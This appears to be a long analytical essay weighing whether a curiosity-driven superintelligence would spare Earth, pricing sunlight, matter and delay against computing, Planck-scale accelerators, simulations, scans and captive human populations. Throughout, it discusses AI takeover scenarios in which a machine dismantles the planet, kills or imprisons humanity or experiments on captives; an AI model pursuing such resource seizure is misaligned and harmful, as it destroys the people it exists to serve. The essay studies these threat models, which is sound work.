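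The first panels are small enough that the machine could probably launch them without disturbing anyone, but a larger start would let it finish the swarm sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's post that the damage from very fast industrial growth on Earth matters much more than the loss of sunlight to a Dyson swarm.

Suppose industry on Earth, powered by a source such as nuclear fusion, gave off heat equal to one percent of the planet's sunlight. That is 3.4 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. To keep the climate livable, a superintelligence would have to stop expanding its industry on Earth at around that level, or move it into space.

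If the machine would otherwise have grown a hundred times larger before leaving, the limit delays it by the time that growth takes, which is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ doublings. The faster its industry doubles, the shorter the delay. It is six or seven months if industry doubles every month, and less than four weeks if industry doubles every four days.

Published guesses about the delay fall in the same range. Christiano expects a delay closer to a month than a year, and only hours or days if AI advances as abruptly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts it at probably under a month and very likely under a year. Neither source gives a calculation, and Redwood calls its notes low-effort, so these are informed guesses at best.

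### What a delay costs

A machine that wants to study other galaxies has limited time, because the expansion of space carries them out of reach. They become unreachable once they cross the *event horizon*, the distance beyond which light leaving now will never arrive. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) explains that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of the distant universe, have already crossed it. We see them as they were long ago, and nothing sent from Earth today could reach them.

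The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that the relative loss is about one part in five billion for each year of delay, or one part in 60 billion for each month.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about four billion bright galaxies. At Ord's rate, a year's delay puts most of one galaxy out of reach. If a typical galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, some 250 billion, each second of delay puts more than 6,000 stars out of reach. Leaving Earth its sunlight gives up half a billionth of one star's output, so even a short delay would be a far larger loss to a machine with the universe to explore.

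As a share of everything the machine might learn, though, the loss is still negligible unless the machine is impatient. Suppose it values learning a year from now slightly less than learning today, by a fraction $r$ called its *discount rate*. A short delay of $t$ years then costs it roughly

$$(2 \times 10^{-10} + r)\,t$$

of the total. The first term is Ord's figure for the galaxies. With no discounting, a month costs about $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$. With a discount rate of one percent a year, it costs about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 50 million times as much. None of the four definitions of learning sets a discount rate, so this is one more choice for the designers, and it affects the price of sparing Earth more than almost any fact about astronomy.

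Rivals would also make the machine hurry. Christiano points out that a few days' head start hardly changes how much all the AIs together can obtain, but it can greatly change one AI's share. Waiting may have advantages too. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that a civilization could compute far more in a later, colder universe. Even so, the machine would want to secure distant matter while it was still within reach.

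### Three levels of sparing

How much the machine gives up also depends on how much of people's present surroundings it keeps.

If the machine spares the planet and its natural sunlight, people keep everything they have now. The machine loses $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light, all of Earth's matter, and whatever time protecting the climate at the start delays it.

**The planet with artificial light.** The machine takes the sunlight and gives people lamps. Whether Earth would freeze depends on where the machine's waste heat goes. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze once a Dyson sphere enclosed the Sun, but a Dyson swarm has to give off the energy it uses as heat, or it overheats. If the swarm orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and gave off heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as many watts as before, now as infrared. Plants can't grow on infrared,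 but the planet might stay warm enough to live on.

In that case the machine would only have to supply light. Lighting the crops takes 80 terawatts, or two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. Lighting the forests and oceans as well would take much more. If the machine sent its waste heat elsewhere and had to warm Earth separately, artificial light would save it little. The machine would still give up all of Earth's matter, so artificial light wouldn't help if it were short of rock and metal.

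**The people alone in a small habitat.** Here the machine dismantles the planet and houses everyone in space. A habitat needs far less mass than a planet because it can hold in its air with walls instead of gravity. Suppose each person gets a deliberately generous 10,000 tonnes of structure, soil, air and shielding. Eight billion people then need 80 trillion tonnes, about one part in 75 million of Earth's mass. Growing their food takes the same 80 terawatts of light as before, or less if the machine can make food without plants.

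Redwood Research ranks the options in the same order, with preserving an intact Earth using more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter. It still guesses that preserving Earth would use less than a billionth of all the resources the machine could eventually reach. That total includes other galaxies, so the guess doesn't apply to a machine limited to the solar system.

The habitat frees nearly all of Earth's matter for the machine, but it may be the slowest option at the start, which matters if the machine is in a hurry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that air, food and a safe place to live are free on Earth but become expensive products once someone takes the planet apart. To keep everyone alive, the machine would have to build homes for eight billion people and move them in before it seriously damaged the planet. That would be a minor project for a machine with a finished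 Dyson swarm, but for one still confined to Earth it could take longer than protecting the climate.

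## Pricing the other uses of the same atoms and sunlight

Sparing Earth means giving up half a billionth of the Sun's light and half the mass of the rocky planets. The size of the loss depends on what the machine would otherwise do with them. It could compute, run physical experiments, or make new things to study, such as other biospheres and other kinds of mind. These uses threaten Earth if the machine needs something only Earth can supply, or if more resources always help, so that Earth's share is still worth taking after the machine has taken everything else.

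### Computation

Erasing information takes energy. When a computer resets a bit to zero, the record of what the bit used to be has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the smallest possible amount in 1961. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives it as

$$E = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, erasing one bit costs at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Earth's sunlight would therefore pay for

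$$\frac{1.74 \times 10^{17}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 6 \times 10^{37}$$

erasures a second. The Sun's whole output would pay for about $1.3 \times 10^{47}$.

Real chips are nowhere near this limit. Suppose that an AI chip from 2025 uses about a kilowatt to do two quadrillion 16-bit arithmetic operations a second. Each operation then uses half a trillionth of a joule, about 170 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This slightly overstates the chip's inefficiency, because one such operation erases many bits. Still, the machine could gain far more by improving its chips than by adding Earth's sunlight to a Dyson swarm's supply. But better chips don't make Earth any safer, because if they did a million times as much computing per joule, the sunlight that falls on Earth could also power a million times as much computing.

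The machine could also run its computers cold. Erasing a bit at 30 kelvin takes a tenth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, so the same sunlight could power ten times as many erasures. But a surface at 30 kelvin radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square meter, so the machine would need 10,000 times the radiator area. The extra computation would therefore require more metal rather than more light, and Earth holds a much larger share of the solar system's accessible metal than it receives of the sun's light.

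#### How much a kilogram can compute

Lloyd also derived a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change into a state that anyone could tell apart from the first, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, however its designers arrange the parts. If all the energy locked up in a kilogram of matter ($mc^2$, or $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules) went into computing, the kilogram could do $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. The limit applies to anything with energy, and Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, uses it to estimate how many operations the whole universe can have performed since it began.

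The one-kilogram version is unlikely to be practical. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful here. A kilogram contains about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit that could change $10^{15}$ times a second, the kilogram would do $10^{40}$ operations a second without exploding. If every operation also erased a bit, six grams of this material would use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 13,000 tonnes would use the Sun's entire output. A machine that computed this way could use Earth's sunlight but would have almost no use for its rock.

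#### Why reversible computing changes the sum

John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off this much heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must. Flipping a bit loses no information, because flipping it again restores it. The operation AND does, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and nobody can tell from a 0 which input produced it.

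In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only operations that it can undo. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps in reverse to clear its memory. The energy goes into each operation and comes back out, much as a battery might lend it and get it back. The computer still has to erase its mistakes. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of operations go wrong, a power supply $P$ supports

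$$N = \frac{P}{\varepsilon\, k_B T \ln 2}$$

operations a second. With one error in ten billion, Earth's sunlight could run 60,000 tonnes of Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer instead of six grams.

The better the machine gets at reversible computing, the less light and the more matter it needs. Bennett's method adds to the need for matter because storing intermediate results takes extra memory. But matter would limit the machine's computing only if its error rate were extraordinarily low. At one error in ten billion operations, the Sun's entire output could power only a 45-millionth of Earth's mass computing at full speed. Powering all of it would require fewer than one error in 450 quadrillion operations. The machine would need Earth's matter sooner if it ran its computers slowly, which reduces the heat, or if it wanted the matter mainly for storage. At one bit per nucleus, Earth could hold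 about $6 \times 10^{49}$ bits.

More matter also doesn't speed up every kind of calculation. A signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of Earth, and in that time each of its bits could change 40 trillion times. Such a computer would be excellent at a trillion separate problems but poor at a long chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the last. Lloyd points out that the way to speed up such a calculation is to make the computer smaller, so that signals travel shorter distances.

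None of this computing needs Earth in particular. A watt collected near Mercury powers as many bit erasures as a watt collected here, and a nucleus from Mars stores a bit as well as one from Earth. Computing also isn't the same as learning, unless the machine's definition of learning includes theorems or simulated worlds.

### Experiments with no natural ceiling

The machine would learn very little from repeating many experiments, such as sequencing a dandelion's genome or mapping the minerals of Mars, even with a larger instrument.

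Some experiments keep improving with size, with no obvious size at which to stop. A bigger telescope can detect fainter objects. Physicists test whether protons ever decay by watching a large tank of water, and twice as much water doubles the chance of seeing a decay in any given year.

The most extreme example is a particle accelerator that reaches the *Planck energy*, $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ electron-volts, about a million billion times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to become inseparable at around that energy. If no new physics turns up at lower energies, no smaller accelerator would show how the two fit together. In *SETI at Planck Energy* (2015), the astrophysicist Brian Lacki worked out what such an accelerator would take and proposed curiosity as a reason aliens might rebuild whole star systems.

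An accelerator has to be large because there is a limit to how hard it can push. Lacki gives its characteristic size as

$$\ell = \frac{E}{qB},$$

where $E$ is the energy a particle must reach, $q$ is its charge and $B$ is the strength of the field. Above a certain strength, an electric field starts to create electrons and positrons out of empty space, so a straight accelerator has to be more than ten times the Sun's radius. If the builders want to use fields that ordinary atoms can survive, it has to be several thousand times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

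The energy requirement is worse, because two particles at the Planck energy almost never interact in the way the experimenter wants. With protons, only one collision in $10^{41}$ would show the effect, and the accelerator would have to supply the energy for all the others too. The table gives Lacki's minimum for a single useful event, assuming the builders waste no other energy. The times in the last column are based on the Sun's present output.

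| Colliding particles | Least energy for one event, expressed as mass | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|
| Protons | 70 Suns | About 1,000 trillion years |
| Electrons | 50 Suns | About 700 trillion years |
| Photons | About 200 Earths | About 8 billion years |
| Neutrinos | A tenth of the Moon | About 30,000 years |

Lacki adds that anyone who wanted good statistics might need thousands of events.

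Earth would contribute almost nothing to this experiment, even though it seems to be the critics' ideal case because it could use up the solar system and still need more. A neutrino collider running on a full Dyson swarm would record its first event after 30,000 years, and leaving Earth its sunlight would delay that event by about seven minutes. The proton collider is out of reach whether or not the machine uses Earth. The energy it needs rises with the cube of the collision energy it aims for, so converting the entire Sun into energy would let it reach about a quarter of the Planck energy. Adding Earth's mass would raise that limit by one part in a million.

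Earth's matter might be more important to the accelerator's structure than to its power supply, since an accelerator thousands of times wider than Earth's orbit could need a great deal of metal. It is also possible that the experiment would work only with Earth's share included, but that would be quite a coincidence given how small the share is.

The machine may never build such an accelerator anyway. Lacki notes that the fields inside would hold so much energy that it would be close to collapsing into a black hole, and he thinks it would need a lot of fine-tuning. He also looked for signs of existing ones. Neutrino and gamma-ray observations suggest that steady accelerators of this kind, each using as much power as a galaxy of stars, are at least 100 million light-years apart on average. This is weak evidence about what curious minds do when they have the means, because it could equally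 be that few such minds exist, and the observations don't rule out accelerators that run in short bursts.

One of Lacki's proposed experiments would use Earth as it is. A neutrino with roughly the Planck energy would heat the seawater it struck and make a click loud enough to detect tens of kilometers away, so a few hundred thousand underwater microphones could turn the oceans into a detector while people went on living beside it. But satellites around the million or so larger icy bodies beyond Neptune would do the same job about ten times faster, so the machine wouldn't need Earth for this experiment either.

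### Other biospheres and other minds

The machine could also use Earth's matter to make something that has never existed, and then study it. This comes closest to what Patel had in mind when he asked about the thing an AI could turn us into. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in general terms that an AI might build other minds to study or interact with. It adds that for almost any values the AI might have, the most fascinating minds it could build would not be human.

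Human minds are very unlikely to be the most interesting ones possible, because evolution didn't select for being interesting and there are vastly more possible minds than human ones. But people don't have to be the most interesting thing possible to survive, because the superintelligence can build something more interesting on Mars. It has a reason to clear Earth only if it has run out of other places to build and still expects the next new mind or biosphere to teach it more than an intact Earth would.

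How soon the superintelligence runs out of matter depends on what it builds. If it builds space habitats instead of planets, using 10,000 tonnes per person, Earth's matter could supply 75 million habitats, each with room for eight billion people and its own species, chemistry or form of government. Growing food for everyone in them would take about 1/64,000 of the Sun's light, which a Dyson swarm could easily spare.

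This is a much more serious rival than a stack of identical robots. Mercury, Venus and Mars would supply another 73 million habitats, so by sparing Earth the machine would give up about half of its possible worlds. Whether that is a heavy loss depends on how much the machine would learn from Earth's 75 million worlds after studying the other 73 million. If it is trying out combinations of a thousand different conditions, even 148 million worlds are too few. If it mainly wants to know how life starts and what kinds of society last, it might have its answer after the first few thousand.

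Some phenomena depend more on time than on the number of atoms available. Life on Earth has been evolving for close to four billion years, and a machine that wanted another biosphere with the same kind of history couldn't get one sooner by using a bigger planet. It could start with organisms it designed, but it would already know a good deal about how they came to be and would learn little from them about how life arises without a designer.

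Societies of machines can surprise even whoever built their first members. They could live inside computers, think faster than people and change more in a year than humanity does in a century. Once the superintelligence understood them, it could also replace them with something stranger, whereas people who are free to go on with their lives remain more or less people. For a superintelligence that learns quickly, this may be artificial minds' biggest advantage over us. But they would draw on the same supply of light and matter as any other computation, and they would need Earth's share of it no more than other computation does.

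### Questions that absorb everything

A machine can have a use for unlimited resources even if it is trying to answer only one question. The standard example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and say that a program designed to solve the problem might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a similar machine that turns the matter around it into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as well as possible. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, gives Minsky only as a possible source and describes a machine that converts the entire solar system,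 exterminating humanity in the process.

The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a particular function, of which there are infinitely many, lie on one line. One way to attack it is to have a computer check the zeros one after another for an exception. If the hypothesis is false, the computer will eventually find one, but if it is true, the computer can go on checking forever without settling the matter, and there will always be more zeros for additional hardware to check.

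The other way is to look for a proof, and the crudest method is to try every possible string of symbols. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of strings. With a year of Earth's sunlight, running at Landauer's limit and very generously assuming only one erasure per string, the machine could try every string up to 150 bits long, or about 19 typed characters. A year of the whole Sun's output would extend this to 181 bits, or about 23 characters. The search can use any amount of matter and sunlight, but using two billion times as much sunlight adds only about four characters.

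A sensible machine would not look for a proof by brute force. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, accepts that the computing power needed for many problems rises so steeply that slightly larger versions become intractable. It disputes that this makes AI weak, because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate gain. A better method may quickly find a proof that brute force would never reach. This weakens the Riemann machine's reason to turn planets into hardware, since a clever enough method makes the extra hardware unnecessary. But if more hardware helps the machine find that method, it still has a reason to want the hardware.

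A proof might not satisfy the machine either, since checking it again for mistakes would always make the machine slightly more certain.

The usual reply is that a curious machine would run out of ideas before it ran out of matter. Jupiter alone has the mass of 318 Earths, and Earth contains enough material for a million billion experiments, each as heavy as the Great Pyramid. If the machine came up with one worthwhile experiment per second, it would need 32 million years to think of that many. On this view, the machine could use a great deal of idle rock elsewhere before it needed Earth's atoms, so it would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

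The reply is right if good experiments are mostly modest in size and each requires a new idea. It is stronger if each idea must build on the previous result, because then a larger computer or more material would not bring the next idea much sooner. Human science seems to work partly this way, since no amount of iron would have enabled anyone to design the Large Hadron Collider in 1850.

The critics are right if the machine can still learn something by reusing an old idea on a larger scale, such as building the same telescope twice as wide, which takes no imagination. They are also right if thousands of separate minds can think of good experiments in parallel, since more matter would then produce more ideas as well as more equipment. They need only one question that the machine can keep learning more about by using extra resources, and the Planck accelerator, the search for zeros and the collection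 of living worlds are all candidates.

Research that could use everything may still gain very little from Earth's share. That share amounts to seven minutes in 30,000 years for the neutrino collider, but half of the collection of worlds. The critics' case is therefore much stronger for a machine that needs rock and metal to build things than for one that mainly needs power, and it is strongest if the machine can't get at the metal inside the giant planets or the Sun.

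## Estimating what an intact Earth would teach that cheaper means would not

The machine could learn much of what Earth can teach without keeping the planet intact, so it would lose only the rest by dismantling it. A *substitute* is anything that would yield the same knowledge as the living Earth but take fewer resources, such as a scan, a small captive population or a simulation. If the machine could learn 99 percent of what an intact Earth would teach it from a scan and a few thousand captives, only the remaining one percent would give it a reason to leave the planet alone.

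### What exists now and what is still to come

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks of sugar water and left them to evolve. Every day his group moved a little from each flask into a fresh one, and every 500 generations it froze a sample. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to eat it.

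The living bacteria in Lenski's experiment supply a *flow* of new information, in addition to the *stock* in his freezer, which anyone can examine at leisure. Nobody could have found a citrate-eating bacterium in the freezer in 1990, because none had evolved yet.

The superintelligence has to copy the information already on Earth, including its genomes, fossils, libraries and memories, only once. But an intact Earth would keep producing new information as life and history continued, and no copy made today contains that.

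### How much there is to copy

In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) multiplied the estimated number of cells in each major group of living things by the average length of that group's genome. The total was $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, give or take about two thirds. Plants hold about two thirds of the total, bacteria and similar microbes hold most of the rest, and animals hold less than one percent. Since DNA has four letters, each letter carries two bits, so the total is about $10^{38}$ bits.

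Nearly all of this is repetition. An oak has almost the same genome in every cell, and a colony of bacteria may consist of billions of near-identical copies. Landenmark and colleagues count every base pair as unique information because, they argue, even two clones interact differently with their surroundings, and a species needs a minimum number of members to survive. Their count is a reasonable way to measure how much the biosphere does, but it overstates how much a machine could learn by reading genomes, since reading the same one again would teach it nothing.

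Suppose there are a trillion species of microbe, each with a genome of 3.2 million base pairs, the average that Landenmark and colleagues use. One copy of each genome takes $6 \times 10^{18}$ bits. Suppose also that each of Earth's $5 \times 10^{30}$ cells has one mutation found nowhere else. Recording where a mutation is and what it changed takes about 23 bits, so the full list takes about $10^{32}$ bits. That is still only a millionth of the original total, and most of the list would teach the machine little beyond how often mutations happen.

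Storing this information would take relatively little matter. At one bit per atomic nucleus, the density Lloyd considered for ordinary matter, one copy of each microbial genome would weigh less than a milligram. All $10^{38}$ bits, including repetitions, would take about ten billion tonnes, or two parts in a trillion of Earth's mass.

Human memories take up even less. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) says the brain has about 100 billion neurons with perhaps 10,000 connections each, or $10^{15}$ connections in total. If the machine needs ten bits per connection, a record of eight billion brains would take $8 \times 10^{25}$ bits and weigh eight kilograms.

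The harder part is knowing what to record. Victorian collectors kept birds' eggs because they were pretty. In the 1960s the ecologist Derek Ratcliffe weighed the shells in British collections and found that those of peregrine falcons had become thinner since the late 1940s, soon after farmers began to use the pesticide DDT. He could not have found this from a catalog of the eggs' colors and markings. A careful machine would therefore keep frozen tissue, soil and whole organisms as well as data. Even a tonne of material from each of ten million species would be only ten million tonnes. The machine therefore has a reason to collect thoroughly before it dismantles anything, but once it has these samples, they give it hardly any reason to spare Earth.

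### The zoo hypothesis

Fifty years before Musk made a case for leaving a living planet undisturbed, astronomers made one while trying to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and that "they have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo."

Ball reasoned that the most advanced civilizations would control the universe, because they would have destroyed, tamed or absorbed most of those that lagged behind. He noted that people already set land aside for nature and leave some isolated peoples alone. IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis* quotes his description of the perfect zoo, whose animals "do not interact with, and are unaware of, their zookeepers." *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Ball added that we would never find such keepers,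 because they don't want us to and have the technology to make sure of it.

Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, discussed in more detail what the keepers gain by leaving us alone. He cited an argument by Kuiper and Morris that full contact with a superior civilization would abort our development, because that civilization could teach us everything we might have discovered. Ball also wrote that if somebody out there could squash us and hasn't, then either we are "more valuable to him alive than squashed" or we are at least not much in his way.

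*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) lists Martyn Fogg's 1987 *interdict hypothesis* as a relative of Ball's. Fogg supposed that civilizations had settled the galaxy long before there were people on Earth, and that by then they valued knowledge above territory, so they agreed to keep out of systems with native life. Ball and Fogg were in effect writing about curiosity-maximizing superintelligences. According to *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012), the observers in all versions of the zoo idea are something like scientists, whose ultimate goal is knowledge and understanding.

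#### Why astronomers doubt it

Most objections concern whether civilizations could agree to leave Earth alone. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) reports on an analysis by Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who point out that many civilizations with separate origins would have to accept the same rules and keep to them, perhaps for billions of years, while also hiding their waste heat and space debris. A single early civilization might have imposed the rules on all later ones, but *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) judges such total control improbable. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) describes a simple model in which civilizations usually form several groups that have no contact with each other. One group could hold the whole galaxy only if civilizations were numerous, lasted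 several million years on average, and arose no more than a few million years apart.

These objections don't apply to a superintelligence in sole control of the solar system. It has nobody to reach an agreement with and no reason to hide from the people who built it.

But those people create a different problem for the zoo, because they know about the machine. They have probably been asking it questions, and their science and politics already center on it. If Kuiper and Morris are right, the independent development that made Earth worth watching ended when the machine started to answer. That development wouldn't resume if the machine stopped answering and withdrew, because people would still remember it.

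Our survival is also weak evidence that curious minds spare planets. The silence fits equally with a galaxy that has nobody else in it, or one whose inhabitants ignore us because we have nothing they want, which Ball himself called a likely but very unpopular answer. Lampton (2013), in *Information-driven societies and Fermi's paradox*, doubts that advanced civilizations would need fleets of starships or self-replicating probes to explore the galaxy. If they can learn what they want from far away, Earth is intact because nobody has come, not because anyone chose to spare it. Besides, only people whose planet is still intact can ask whether planets are spared.

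The part of the zoo hypothesis that still holds is the sensible point that an observer has to leave people alone to learn what they do when left alone. This would give the machine a reason to spare Earth only if it wanted that knowledge and found no way to get it with fewer resources.

### Scans, captives and copies

The table gives rough estimates of what the superintelligence would give up under each of the main arrangements. The range for simulated brains uses Nick Bostrom's estimate that a brain performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second.

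| Arrangement | Matter | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Intact Earth with its sunlight | $6 \times 10^{21}$ tonnes | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts |
| Eight billion people in space habitats | $8 \times 10^{13}$ tonnes | $8 \times 10^{13}$ watts of light for crops |
| 10,000 captives in a habitat | $10^{8}$ tonnes | $10^{8}$ watts of light for crops |
| Eight billion brains simulated in real time on 2025 chips | The chips and their cooling | $4 \times 10^{11}$ to $4 \times 10^{14}$ watts |
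| The same simulation at Landauer's limit, one bit erased per operation | Very little | 2,000 to 2 million watts |
| A stored scan of every brain | 8 kilograms | Almost none |

Every substitute would take far fewer resources than an intact Earth. A simulation might take more or less than a captive population, depending on how good the superintelligence's chips are, and they would presumably be good.

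#### A scan in storage

A scan preserves only the stock of information that exists when it is made. The critics' website If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI with some interest in history might preserve our brains, or record in a file how our atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive. It adds that the AI might sell copies of the record to distant aliens. The AI would not need to keep Earth intact for any of this. If it later has a new question about the people of 2026, it can consult the file, and if the file is detailed enough, it can start a simulation from it.

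#### A small captive population

Ten thousand living people would keep producing new information as they had children, quarreled, invented words and grew old, and a machine could use them to test its theories of human biology or psychology. It could also experiment on these captives by changing one thing at a time, whereas on an intact Earth it would watch a single history with no control group. Astral Codex Ten describes grim versions of such experiments, in which the machine lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer for comparison, or keeps people in tanks and pokes at them to see what happens.

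A village of 10,000 people is too small to teach the machine some of what Earth could. Suppose one person in a million has a talent or an illness that would teach it something new. The village has about a one percent chance of including such a person, while Earth has about 8,000 of them. Ten thousand people also can't have a world war or a global stock market, and they will probably end up speaking one language.

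Captivity may also change what the machine is trying to study. In the 1940s Rudolf Schenkel watched wolves that the Basel zoo had put together in one small enclosure, and he described a constant struggle for rank. His description was accurate for those captive wolves, but it shaped how people thought about wolves in general for decades. When L. David Mech later watched wolves in the wild, he found that a typical pack is a pair of parents with their young, and that the parents lead because they are the parents.

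A superintelligence would know about this danger and might correct for it, or build a habitat whose inhabitants didn't know they were captives. Such a habitat would be closer to Ball's perfect zoo and would still use only a tiny part of Earth's mass.

#### Simulations

Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that the machine would rely on simulations. It would scan all humans and vaporize the physical ones as unnecessary and inconvenient. It would then run many crude simulations, and perhaps a few detailed ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Next it would simulate a trillion other beings that resemble intelligent life, to see whether their neural networks settle into interesting states. After that it would lose interest in the subject and take Earth apart for a particle accelerator.

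He offers this as a prediction without any calculation, but Bostrom's figures suggest that the computing would be cheap. In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom estimated what it would take to reproduce all the thinking that humans have ever done. He assumed 100 billion people who each lived for 50 years, used the range for one brain given above, and put the total at $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations. At Landauer's limit, Earth's sunlight pays for $6 \times 10^{37}$ bit erasures a second. If each operation erases one bit, the upper estimate takes

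$$\frac{10^{36}}{6 \times 10^{37}} \approx 0.017\ \text{seconds}.$$

Multiplying out Bostrom's assumptions gives a total about 15 times higher than the one he states, but that many operations would still use only a quarter of a second of Earth's sunlight. If every operation erased a thousand bits, they would use about four minutes of it. Even on chips from 2025, which do about two trillion operations per joule, his stated upper estimate would use about a month of sunlight.

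The estimate covers only brains. Bostrom proposed simulating the surroundings in just enough detail that the people inside wouldn't notice anything odd. But to learn what people would really do, a machine would also have to simulate their surroundings accurately, including the weather and the germs.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to simulate a forest. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that the biosphere reads more than $10^{24}$ DNA letters per second, with a ceiling of about $10^{39}$ if every cell read all its DNA at once. They acknowledge that the ceiling is far too high. Even if reading a letter took only as much energy as erasing one bit, reading at that rate would use 17 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the gap between the two figures shows how uncertain any estimate for a simulation would be.

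Alexander's crude simulations, which he compares to the computer game SimCity, have a different weakness. Each SimCity citizen is only a bundle of preferences about traffic. Anyone who builds such citizens has to decide beforehand what matters about people, so the simulation mostly works out the consequences of what its builder already believed. To test those beliefs, the machine has to compare them with real people or with simulations detailed enough to behave like real people, and it would need one or the other for as long as it had doubts.

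#### Altered humans

The machine could also change people rather than just watch them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, it would start to find sentient lizard-people more interesting than humans.

Altered humans need about as much room and food as ordinary ones, so they use more resources per person than any other substitute. The machine would mainly learn about other possible minds from them. It would also learn something about ours, much as a mechanic learns what a part does by taking it out. But the more it alters people, the less it can learn from them about what unaltered people would have done next. In Scientific American, Schmidhuber makes the related prediction that people who upload their minds into computers would have to "change beyond recognition" to keep up with rapidly evolving AIs.

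### Processes that have no shortcut

Defenders of an intact Earth can reply that some processes are impossible to predict without running them. Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*, and his favorite example is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with a row of squares that are all white except for a black one in the middle, and a rule produces each new row from the one above. If a square or its right-hand neighbor is black, the square below it gets the opposite color to the left-hand neighbor. Otherwise it gets the same color as the left-hand neighbor. The colors down the middle column look random. Wolfram suspects that nobody can find the millionth color with much less work than computing the rows one by one, and in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof.

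Charles Bennett, whose work on reversible computing saves so much energy, also proposed a way to measure how much work has gone into making a thing. He called it *logical depth*. Roughly, it is the time that a computer needs to produce the thing from its shortest description, or from one only slightly longer. Write $x$ for the thing, $K(x)$ for the length of its shortest program, $T(p)$ for the number of steps program $p$ takes, and $s$ for a small allowance. Then

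$$D_s(x) = \min\{\,T(p) : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ and } |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}.$$

A blank page is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A page of random letters is shallow too, because its shortest description is more or less the page itself, which prints just as quickly. A living cell is probably deep, because the laws of chemistry and the early Earth have fairly short descriptions, but getting from there to a cell seems to take an enormous number of steps. Bennett also proved that a fast and simple process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep.

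If human history is irreducible in Wolfram's sense and deep in Bennett's, the machine can't work out the year 2126 with a formula and has to go through the steps. But both ideas imply only a minimum number of steps and don't limit how fast the machine can take them.

Schmidhuber's Scientific American essay puts all human brains together at no more than $10^{30}$ meaningful operations a second, a much higher figure than Bostrom's. At Landauer's limit, Earth's sunlight could power 60 million times that much computation, enough to run a century of human thought in under a minute. The machine couldn't really run that fast if the simulated people talked to each other. A tenth-of-a-second pause in conversation would last less than two billionths of a second, in which light travels half a meter, so the hardware simulating all eight billion people would have to fit into a space that size without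 melting. At a thousand times normal speed, light could travel 30 kilometers during the same pause, so the computer could be as large as a city, and a century would take five weeks.

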